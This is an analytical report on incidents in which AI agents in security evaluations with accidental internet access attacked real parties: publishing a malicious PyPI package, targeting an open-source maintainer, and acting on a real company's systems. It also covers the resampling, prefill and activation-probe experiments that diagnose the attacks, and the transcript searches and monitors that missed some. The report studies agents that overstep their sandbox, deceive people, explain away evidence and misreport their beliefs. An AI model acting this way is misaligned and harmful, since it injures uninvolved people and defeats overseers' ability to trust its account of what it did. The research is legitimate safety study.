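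One of the agents considered e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that writing to a "real researcher" could amount to social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and asked the other agents for their consent. Another agent objected that this would go outside the sandbox, and the first dropped the plan. This hesitation is hard to reconcile with a belief that everyone outside the test was simulated. At AISI, by contrast, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was deceiving as personas.

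The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Some also wrongly thought that Hugging Face might host the scorer or their assigned targets. These mistakes made the attack seem more useful than it was, but they did not lead the agents to think that Hugging Face was simulated or that they were authorised to attack it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Knowing better which systems were real would not have prevented the attack, because the agents already knew that Hugging Face was outside their task.

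### What the transcript searches can show

Anthropic began its first search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The incidents involved six runs, four of which were the Opus 4.7 attacks on one company.

That search missed the January incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to search quickly, and the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, which is conducting an independent review.

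Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its own security testers, many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and records from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

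This is reasonably good evidence that attacks this serious were rare in the records Anthropic searched. The search found all four known cases, which suggests that the method works on incidents of this type, but that can't show how many unknown ones it missed. A model reviewing transcripts may also accept a mistaken agent's account of its surroundings, and one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack for that reason.

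The searches do not provide a useful rate of attacks. The first search found six attacking runs, or about one in 23,500. Adding the January run and dividing by the second search's total gives about one in 69 million. Almost all of the difference comes from the extra transcripts, most of which gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. A meaningful rate would count only runs in which the connection was open and the model had some reason to look beyond its assigned target.

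AISI's tests come closer to that, because every run had internet access. Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Nine of those were among the 43 runs Mythos 5 attempted, a rate of about one in five, and the tenth was by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. But these figures come from a single evaluation over a few days, some of the prompts were faulty, and the runs affected one another because later agents used what earlier ones had left online. The results show that the behaviour can be common for a particular model under particular conditions, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens elsewhere.

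The searches also cover only part of the problem. Anthropic looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that mistook an internal production server for a test copy but never contacted a public address. It reported only serious cases, which might exclude brief intrusions that did little damage. The records Anthropic lists as searched don't include customers' everyday use of its models, and coding agents have deleted live databases in that kind of use.

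Reports from victims are unlikely to fill the gap. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations affected by the incidents it found in July. It reached two at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

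## How agents misread the evidence that a system is real

In most of these incidents, the model's tool outputs contained signs that its target was real. Anthropic investigated how models interpreted such signs in the incidents from its own tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues did the same for the attack on the open-source maintainer.

### What an agent should conclude

An agent whose prompt says that it is in a simulation without internet access has good reason to believe this at first. Suppose that, given the prompt, a simulation is 99 times as likely as a real system, so the probability that the system is real is 1%. The agent then makes five independent observations, each three times as likely in a real system as in a simulation. One might be a website's check that its visitor is human, which few test designers would bother to imitate.

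Each observation multiplies the odds of "real" by three, so five observations multiply them by 3⁵ = 243, from 1 to 99 up to 243 to 99. The probability of "real" is then 243 / (243 + 99), or about 71%. After each of the first four observations, the probability is 3%, 8%, 21% and 45% respectively, so the agent should still favour "simulated" after the fourth and switch to "real" after the fifth.

Given the same five observations as the agent that reached 71%, an agent that reads them all as neutral multiplies the odds by one each time, so its probability of "real" stays at 1%. For an agent that reads each observation as three times as likely in a simulation, the probability falls to about 0.004%.

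An agent can also judge each observation correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. If it starts again from the prompt's 1% every time, each observation raises the probability that the system is real to only 3%, and the agent dismisses the observation because 3% is still small. After five observations, it has counted the prompt's statement five times instead of once and never combined the evidence.

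The example assumes that the observations are independent. Five pages from one website are weaker evidence than five independent observations, because a designer who copied the site would have copied all of them. If the five observations were worth only two independent ones, the right answer would be about 8%. For the same reason, an agent that has seen a thousand realistic outputs cannot simply multiply a thousand ratios.

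### The same evidence, alone and in context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it came across while trying to publish its package on PyPI. It showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems.

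During the run, the model's chain of thought clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and did not address the question in the remaining 27%. In one of the three cases, the model tried to register with PyPI, met the site's bot protection, and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". It withdrew this judgement in its next action.

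More often, the model assumed a bigger simulation to explain what it saw. After finding several real internet domains, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". A sufficiently elaborate simulation can explain any observation, so an agent that assumes one will treat every realistic detail as neutral evidence. But the designers would have had to build each of those details, and few designers would build working copies of dozens of e-mail providers for one exercise. The model should have become less confident that it was in a simulation as its explanation required a larger one.

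The comparison between 79% and 1% overstates the error somewhat. The separate copies had not seen the prompt, so they had no strong reason at the start to expect a simulation. They were also answering a direct question, while the 1% counts only what the working model wrote without being asked, and an agent doing a task need not comment on every output. Still, the prompt should affect how much evidence the agent needs to change its mind, not whether a piece of evidence suggests a real system or a simulation. In 72% of its actions, the model commented on the output and treated it as part of the simulation.

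The internal research model reasoned about the question at much greater length, using roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In its chain of thought, it labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged 66% of it to be real.

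The research model had some evidence that it was in a simulation. A well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies arrived faster than the model thought possible over a real connection. But internet providers presented genuine security certificates, which suggested that the system was real. The model's mistake was to give too much weight to the evidence for a simulation.

Anthropic also replayed the deliberation many times, a form of resampling (rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing it). In 75% of the replays, the model concluded that the internet was simulated, so its original conclusion was not a rare accident.

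Part of the difference between the 31% and 1% figures comes from what Anthropic counted, so the figures alone don't show that the research model was far more open to the evidence than Mythos 5. The research model's figure covers only the stretch in which it was debating whether the system was real, while the figure for Mythos 5 covers a whole run in which it hardly debated the question.

Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, meaning that the model reads evidence in the way that lets it continue the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call it motivated reasoning. When a follow-up message told the research model that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality, the model conceded the bias at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28% of answers, it also changed its conclusion to "real". But the message had already described the bias, and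 a model that tends to agree with its users might concede the point even if it were false. The content of the concessions is more useful. In one answer, the model admitted that it had demanded impossibly strong proof that the internet was real while taking signs of a fake at face value.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated other people's machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. At one point it noticed that all the machines in a network had started at the same time, and inferred that someone had just set them up for a capture-the-flag exercise. An ordinary company's servers would also start at the same time if the company deployed them automatically. When Anthropic later asked the model what it was dealing with, 79% of its answers said that the machines had been built for the exercise, and 21% said that they belonged to a real organisation taking part in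 it. It never correctly said that they belonged to an unrelated third party.

### How one model's answer changed during a run

Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this changed greatly over the run's nearly 1,900 actions.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
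|---|---|
| Shortly after the model committed to the malicious package, around action 70 | About 88% |
| Up to about action 170 | About 60% |
| Around action 250 | About 15% |
| From there to the first context compaction, around action 870 | Between 5% and 25% |
| After the first compaction, including the package's publication around action 1,400 | Close to zero |
| Just after the second compaction, around action 1,690 | About 40% |
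| The rest of the run | About 30% |

The model's confidence that the system was real fell most steeply while it was trying one e-mail provider after another to get an account. A long series of working providers, each with its own sign-up rules, is better evidence of the real internet than of a simulation, and nothing in that work suggested a simulation. The model's answers therefore moved against the evidence, and it was most confident that it was in a simulation when it published the package and outside machines began to install it.

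Anthropic takes the early peak to suggest that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. This seems fair, but a model can acknowledge that an action might affect real systems and still think that unlikely. The peak shows that the possibility had occurred to the model, but not how seriously the model took it.

The answers also depended on who would read them, which has no bearing on whether PyPI is real and should not change an honest estimate. When Anthropic presented its question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The share was 13% immediately after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions, but that gap is too small to rely on.

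Follow-up questions could change the estimate too. At action 81, Anthropic asked for the probability that the target was real infrastructure belonging to someone outside the exercise, and the model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. By the arithmetic of the worked example, going from 5% to 1% takes an observation about five times as likely in a simulation as in reality, but the only new thing the model had observed was a question about its conduct. Across such exchanges, it became completely certain in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

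These contradictions leave open whether the model misread the evidence or misreported what it had read. To investigate, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's activations into ordinary language. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. If those 44 descriptions are accurate, the model had registered at least some of the evidence correctly but written the opposite.

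All the figures for Mythos 5 come from a single run, so they cannot show how often the model reasons this way. Other language models classified most of the answers and reasoning passages, and Anthropic's staff could not check every label. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions, such as the effect of the private note, than in any one percentage. The model often answered "What's going on?" differently from a direct question about whether it was connected to the real internet.

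### Arguments that a real person was simulated

Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the maintainer whom Mythos 5 had attacked was real. From the answers, they listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid, then counted how often each one appeared. An answer could contain several.

The most common argument, in 90% of answers, concerned a file named CLAUDE.md in the maintainer's project. Such a file contains instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took it as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a character whom the exercise's designers had planted. But human programmers who use the assistant also keep this file in their projects. The file is about as likely to be there whether or not the maintainer is a real person, so it should not change the model's estimate of which is true. The same objection applies to the 83% of answers that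 cited the mention of AI coding tools in the maintainer's profile.

In 86% of answers, Mythos 5 also argued that the maintainer's account was being run from inside the exercise. Its evidence was records from the practice network, which showed a machine there regularly looking up the addresses of GitHub and other popular services. But many computers contact GitHub every few minutes, and the records did not link any of this activity to the maintainer.

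Some of the arguments were circular. In 34% of answers, the model reasoned that an exercise must have a reliable solution, that designers could not rely on a stranger to run an attacker's code, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution, which is in dispute. Without that assumption, the same premises lead to the opposite conclusion. If responsible designers would not build an exercise around attacking a stranger, an agent whose plan requires attacking an apparent stranger has probably left the exercise.

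A subtler mistake, in 21% of answers, was to treat the match between the project's subject and the exercise's theme as evidence that the project was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had found the project by searching GitHub for words related to that theme, so anything it found would match, whoever owned it. An agent has to remember how it found such evidence in order to judge it.

In 12% of answers, the model cited the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. A true date can look false to a model because of how it was trained. In about 1% of answers, the model treated agreement between independent sources about the date as a sign of a very good simulation, which gets the evidence backwards. Agreement is evidence of reality, because a designer has to work to make false sources consistent, while real ones agree without any effort.

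Every invalid justification that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, because carelessness alone should produce some errors in each direction. But some imbalance was to be expected because the maintainer was real, which left models with good arguments for that conclusion and mostly bad ones for a simulation. A cleaner test would ask the same question about someone who was simulated and check whether the invalid justifications then supported the conclusion that the person was real.

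The investigators' 100 invented security scenarios offer a partial check on whether models automatically call everything simulated. GitHub and the other internet services in these scenarios were simulated, yet all the models except OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, so models do not call everything simulated automatically. In one passage, Mythos 5 argued that no practice network could hold a genuine GitHub certificate and concluded that it had reached the real site. However, the investigators had tried to make the scenarios convincing, and they counted statements about services, not about the people a model wanted to attack.

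Two other findings make simple carelessness a less likely explanation. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not account for them. Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in 25 continuations of the incident with simulated tools. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid justifications.

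The investigators checked whether new evidence could explain this change. They gave Claude Opus 5 the tool calls and results from each continuation, without Mythos 5's reasoning. As in the worked example, they asked how much more or less probable each result would be if the maintainer were connected to the exercise. Opus 5 found that the evidence counted against a connection in 18 continuations, favoured neither side in six and supported a connection in one. A human check would be more convincing, because Opus 5 used many of the same invalid arguments when it was asked about the maintainer. But such errors would have led it to see connections that were not there, and it mostly found evidence against a connection.

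In a further experiment, the investigators told models to gather information about the maintainer before deciding whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 still said in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models said in most runs that the maintainer was real. The tools in this experiment were themselves simulated, so it is unclear what a careful agent should have concluded from them.

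### How a summary carries the error forward

Context compaction may leave an agent with its conclusions but not the observations behind them. Järviniemi and colleagues applied the test's compaction process to the incident transcript, at a point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code. The resulting summary used the words "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet.

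It also presented an inference as fact, stating beside the CLAUDE.md file that the "maintainer is a Claude Code AI agent". The investigators corrected this to say that the maintainer uses Claude Code, which is all the file supports. An agent resuming work from the original wording might count the file twice by treating it as new evidence for a conclusion already drawn from it.

In the worked example, the agent should put the probability that the system is real at 45% after four observations. If it then compacts its history into a summary that records only that the environment is simulated, it starts again from about 1%, and the fifth observation raises its estimate to 3% instead of 71%. An agent that compacts its history often enough could encounter strong evidence throughout a long task without ever having enough of it in context at once to conclude that the system is real.

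In Anthropic's PyPI transcript, acknowledgement of possible harm fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second, though neither gave the model any new information about the outside world. Anthropic does not explain the difference, and two compactions in one run are too few to show which effect is more common. But they do show that rewriting the history can change the model's answer as much as evidence from hundreds of actions.

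The misleading labels do not fully explain the error. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced "personas" with "people" and made similar corrections before all their experiments, yet Mythos 5 still frequently claimed that the maintainer was simulated. They did not run the same experiments with the original wording, so it is unknown how much the labels contributed. The researchers also prepared 16 further clarifications, such as a note that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. With about four of these in the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, though these answers do not show whether its actions also changed.

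An agent's private notes can preserve a mistake in the same way. In one of the answers where the internal research model gave up its theory of a replica internet, it said it would have to rewrite part of its notes to itself so that they recorded only what it had verified.

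## Whether the mistaken belief causes the harmful action

The agents in these incidents often wrote that their targets were simulated, and often misread evidence to reach that conclusion, but this does not establish that the belief caused the attacks. If an agent attacks because it does not know that its target is real, correcting the belief should stop it. An agent that says "simulated" because that lets it continue should keep attacking after the correction and only change what it writes. An agent may also know that the target is real but wrongly think it has permission to attack.

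A simple calculation helps separate these cases. Suppose that continuing an attack is worth B if the target belongs to the exercise, and does harm H if the target is a real system whose owner has not agreed to the attack. Let p be the probability that the target is such a system. Continuing makes sense only if (1 − p)B is greater than pH, that is, if p is below B/(B + H). If the harm is 99 times the gain, the agent should stop once p passes 1%.

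An ignorant agent underestimates p. An indifferent agent gives H too low a value. For example, if it stops only when p reaches 90%, it is acting as if the harm were a ninth of the gain. An agent with mistaken authorisation also underestimates p, but because it wrongly believes the owner has consented.

Nobody claims that language models do this calculation before acting, and Anthropic writes that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. But the calculation suggests an experiment in which researchers change the evidence about whether the system is real or the action is permitted, and see if the model's actions change.

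### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

When Anthropic disclosed the first three of its incidents on 30 July 2026, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) The models had been told in their prompts that they were offline, and security exercises often include realistic details, so Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for the models to believe that the systems they found were simulated. It still criticised how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package, whatever the model believed, but was encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped after recognising that a target was real.

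Critics objected that Anthropic relied on the models' own accounts of what they believed. A chain of thought can omit or misstate what led to an action, and the critics suspected that current models often adopt whichever belief lets them finish a task. They also pointed out that the three models had faced three different exercises, so the newest model's decision to stop was poor evidence of progress. They suggested inserting a remark such as "this looks like the real world" into a model's reasoning to see whether it stopped, and placing several models at the same point in one transcript. Other readers found Anthropic's account plausible. They thought a confused model was easier to guard against than one that knows it is acting on real systems and does not care, because a clear signal that it had reached the public internet should stop the confused model.

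Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which predates the disclosure, gives the critics some support. It reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its activations indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. However, a model can be aware that it is breaking a rule and still not realize that what it harms is real.

On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that a deeper analysis was under way. In that analysis, published on 9 September, it changed its diagnosis to biased reasoning and recklessness, by which it means a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. The main change was that Anthropic no longer treated the models' false beliefs as an adequate excuse. It still considers the misconfiguration the immediate cause and believes that none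 of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline. It also found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

### Making the target look real

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which Anthropic edited what a model had seen just before a harmful action and checked whether the model still took that action. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the tool outputs.

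Anthropic chose two points in Mythos 5's PyPI run. At action 58, the model was exploring what it could reach and had not yet done anything harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The edits added signs of either a real system or a fake one, such as real or fake certificate details.

At action 67, signs of a real system raised how often the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88% of reruns, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%. At action 58, it acted outside its sandbox in 74% to 89% of reruns, and the edits again had no clear effect. In one rerun, the model wrote that it seemed to be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

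This is good evidence that the model's statements about reality were not controlling its actions, but a model can say that a target might be real without thinking that it probably is. After the reruns, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged this in 17% of reruns with signs of a real system, 10% with no edit and 3% with signs of a fake one, and the first two figures are too close to tell apart. The edits may therefore have raised p only from very small to small.

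Even a small probability that the registry was real should have stopped the model, because malicious software on a public registry can harm many people and completing a test exercise is worth very little by comparison. A model that continues as often when it notices this possibility as when it doesn't is indifferent to the risk, even if it sincerely considers the risk low.

The original transcript contains other signs of indifference. Five times, Mythos 5 noticed evidence of a live connection but set aside the question of whether it was real, because its next step would succeed either way. It was not considering a harmful action at any of these points. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even after its plan grew to include a search for cryptocurrency. Anthropic calls this negligent.

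But Mythos 5 did respond to an unambiguous statement. When Anthropic added a line to a tool output saying that the connection had reached a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. A model completely indifferent to whether its target was real would have ignored the line, so Mythos 5 seems to have had a very high threshold for stopping. It may also have responded partly out of respect for the limits of the exercise, because the line implied that the host was outside them.

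The internal research model's behaviour depended more on what it believed. It had once recognised a real company and stopped, which encouraged Anthropic in July. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original decision may have been luck. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off within that limit.

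Anthropic then wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning for it, a technique called prefilling. When Anthropic wrote that the situation was real, the model backed off in 100% of reruns. It backed off in 14% when the opening was neutral and in none when Anthropic wrote that the internet was simulated. The neutral opening is the right comparison because it shows the effect of adding any text.

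These results are the clearest evidence that an agent's belief about whether a system is real can control whether it attacks. However, a prefill states the conclusion as if the model had written it, which skips the step where the model's reasoning had failed. When the model had to draw its own conclusion from the company's name, it usually continued the attack.

It is unclear how long the model would have continued the attack. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending it, the model would have about a 50% chance of stopping within 12 stretches, or 120 actions. But Anthropic points out that the model's decisions may be correlated, in which case it could continue indefinitely.

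Two further experiments suggest why the model kept going. In one, Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the targets it had found, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated. In the other, the instructions gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and in every rerun it gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. The lack of an acceptable way to stop therefore seems to have contributed to the attack.

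### Making the lack of permission clear

When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.7 at points during the attack, the model correctly identified its target as a real operating company in 89% of answers and described its access as authorised in 75%. Anthropic also asked it to assign probabilities to three explanations. On average, it assigned 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated real company.

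Anthropic then tested whether the attack depended on the model's beliefs about whether the company was real or about whether it had permission. It added a domain registration record showing the company had existed for years, a banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted, or a stronger prohibition in the user's turn.

| What Anthropic added | Reruns with reading only | Reruns with changes, scans or attempts to bypass a login | All reruns with action against the company |
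|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| Domain registration record | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| Banner forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| Prohibition in the user's turn | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As Anthropic had expected, the registration record made almost no difference, because it confirmed something the model already accepted. The user's prohibition stopped the actions entirely, but that may only show that the model obeys a direct order. The banner is more informative because it came from the target's own system and left the assigned task unchanged. It cut the more serious actions to about a tenth of their previous rate.

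Opus 4.7's main mistake was therefore about authorisation. It questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It also estimated a one-in-four chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. That risk is far too high for deleting a user's account, so this case involves some recklessness too.

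Anthropic also placed other models at the same decision points, as the critics had suggested. At the point where Opus 4.7 discovered the real company, nearly every model acknowledged when asked that the systems were real. But they held back on the next turn in anywhere from about 17% of reruns, for Opus 4.7, to about 82%, for Mythos 5.1. Whether a model knew the systems were real cannot explain such a wide difference.

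The same model's behaviour could also vary greatly with the situation. Opus 5 held back in every rerun at the chosen point in the Mythos 5 transcript, but in almost none at the point where the internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours. The reruns are a better comparison than the original incidents, but they do not show what each model would have done from the start, because they lasted only one turn and each model continued a history that another model had written.

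### When a model's answers and actions disagree

A few clarifications in Mythos 5's summary were enough to change what it said about attacking the open-source maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the clarifications changed its actions.

They resumed the task from the edited summary with simulated tools and allowed up to 50 turns. They ran each model 25 times with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16. Some clarifications were about what was real, such as a warning that the attack would affect real people. Others were about scope and usefulness, including a note that nothing in the practice network used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag.

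Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. The investigators then added a section whose heading instructed the model not to attack. In it, they told the model that the maintainers were real people outside the exercise and that it should undo its earlier actions against them. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs.

These figures count preparation for an attack as well as completed harmful actions. The edited summary still listed the malicious code change among the next steps, so the model was resuming a plan that contradicted the clarifications. This may explain why 16 clarifications had less effect than the one line in Anthropic's experiment, which appeared in the last tool output before the model acted. In Anthropic's tests, reminders about scope also lost much of their effect within a few turns.

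Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where, if asked separately, they said that doing so would harm real people. These were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it wrote more about the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which may explain some of its restraint. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for them to interpret its behaviour with confidence.

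The size of the gap depended on which question the investigators asked. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The evidence that the other models attacked someone they believed was real is therefore weaker.

A direct question may also lead a model to consider something it had not considered while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have connected what it knew about the maintainer with what it was about to do. That is different from weighing the harm and deciding to go ahead, although the danger to the maintainer is the same. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may affect answers to direct questions more than behaviour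 in long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training process.

Mythos 5's tool results were simulated, but suspicion of this probably does not explain its attacks, because the model raised the possibility in only 9% of these runs.

### What the models' activations add

If a model wrote that its target was simulated while its activations represented the target as real, the written belief would look like an excuse. Anthropic looked for such mismatches with two tools. A natural language autoencoder translates activations into ordinary language. It had sometimes indicated a real environment where Mythos 5 wrote "simulated". The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

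With the template lens, Anthropic found signs of uncertainty, such as the word "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable text. Mythos 5 may therefore have been slightly less sure than it sounded, but this small difference does not show that it knew the internet was real.

Anthropic also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (about 4%), the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example by "building a justification for continuing". But the answers contained arguments for continuing, so the autoencoder may only have been describing the text.

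The results for the internal research model are similar. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it said no 225 times. In 210 of those 225 answers it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. The autoencoder showed a stable sign of rationalisation in only ten of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes it somewhat less likely that the ten signs were false alarms, but ten is a small sample.

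Anthropic treats these findings as weak and gives more weight to the models' written reasoning and answers, because it has less experience interpreting resampling results and a rerun may continue misconduct already in the transcript. But resampling has an important advantage for this question because it can show whether a change in evidence changes an action without relying on the model to explain itself.

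### Does harm require a belief that something is fake?

The best evidence that belief matters comes from Anthropic's attempt to recreate the incidents. An automated auditor gave models capture-the-flag tasks on a simulated internet, where the only solution was outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

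Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people or other parties it encountered as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while saying that both the infrastructure and these parties were real. The newer models did severe harm only when they called the environment a simulation.

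This pattern would appear if the model attacked only systems it believed were fake. It would also appear if the model claimed the system was fake as an excuse whenever it attacked. Unlike the resampling experiments, the replication did not change the model's belief, so it cannot show whether the belief or the decision to attack came first.

The lower rates for the newer models also have two possible sources: the models may call their environment fake less often, or they may do harm less often after calling it fake. If a model does harm only when it calls its environment fake, its rate of harm is the first frequency multiplied by the second. A model that calls its environment fake in 90% of runs and does harm in 90% of those would have a rate of 81%. With frequencies of 60% and 50%, the rate would be 30%. These component figures are invented, but Anthropic reports that both frequencies were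 lower for the newer models than for Mythos 5. The newer models had therefore become more cautious even in environments they took to be fake, so better recognition of reality cannot explain the whole improvement.

The replication also has a basic limitation because the models were right about being in a simulation. The auditor tried to provoke misconduct, and its messages from supposed humans may have read like machine-written text. Some of the harmful actions may therefore have followed from a justified belief that nobody real was involved. Those actions would still be out of scope, but they would be weaker evidence that a model would attack real people.

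### Ignorance, indifference and mistaken authorisation

Of the incidents that researchers have tested, the one involving the internal research model comes closest to a harmful action caused by ignorance. The model stopped reliably when told that the situation was real, and continued when told that it was simulated. But its ignorance came partly from misreading evidence that it was able to interpret correctly. Better information would probably help, provided that the model also has an acceptable way to abandon the task.

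Indifference to risk better explains both of Mythos 5's incidents than mistaken belief does. In the PyPI run, stronger signs that its targets were real changed what it wrote but did not reduce its harmful actions, though an unambiguous statement did stop the original plan. In the attack on the maintainer, it continued despite repeated statements that real people would suffer. It may have sincerely believed at times that its targets were simulated, but that belief does not explain why it continued when it had reason to doubt it.

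Opus 4.7 mistakenly thought it was authorised. Telling it more clearly that the company was real would have done little, but forbidding access explicitly would probably have prevented most of the damage. The early version of Opus 4.6 may have made the same mistake. It never questioned its authorisation in its reasoning, and it claimed to be authorised every time Anthropic questioned it later. But Anthropic has not run the corresponding resampling experiments, so it is unknown whether a banner or a prohibition would have stopped it.

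The other cases are harder to classify. From OpenAI's description, the OpenAI model that broke into a website with the same name as its fictional target seems not to have known the website was real, but OpenAI has not published an experiment testing this. The same is true of the coding agents that deleted live databases. The PocketOS agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging is the kind of statement that misled Anthropic in July. Replaying its transcript with the volume clearly labelled as production would be much better evidence.

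An independent review may still change some of these judgements, especially for the incidents that only Anthropic has analysed. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR had not published a report on any of these incidents by early December 2026, and its other work on Anthropic since the agreement does not provide such a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

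## Why models lean towards thinking they are in a test

The agents in the security incidents were taking tests, so their belief was partly true. Everyday use gives a clearer measure of how readily models suspect a test, because there the suspicion is nearly always wrong. OpenAI has published four rates of such suspicion in everyday use, from about 0.01% to 5.4%.

### How often models suspect a test in real use

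OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports the highest rate. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of past work as production or evaluation. The model labelled 5.4% of real production traffic as evaluation-like, along with almost 100% of traditional tests, such as the software-repair problems in SWE-Bench.

GPT-5.2 mistook about one real conversation in 20 for a test. How often it is right when it labels a conversation a test depends on how common tests are. If half of all conversations were tests, about 95% of those it labeled as tests would be tests, but if only one conversation in a thousand were a test, about 2% would be.

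The 5.4% figure probably overstates how often a model at work thinks it is being tested, because OpenAI's question raised the idea of an evaluation and made GPT-5.2 choose. Some users may also paste in exam questions, and a model could understandably mistake those conversations for tests.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a rate measured without asking the models anything. It searched the chains of thought that several models had produced while working for OpenAI's staff in Codex, its coding agent, and found evaluation awareness in 0.76% of these records. This method misses any suspicion that a model did not write down.

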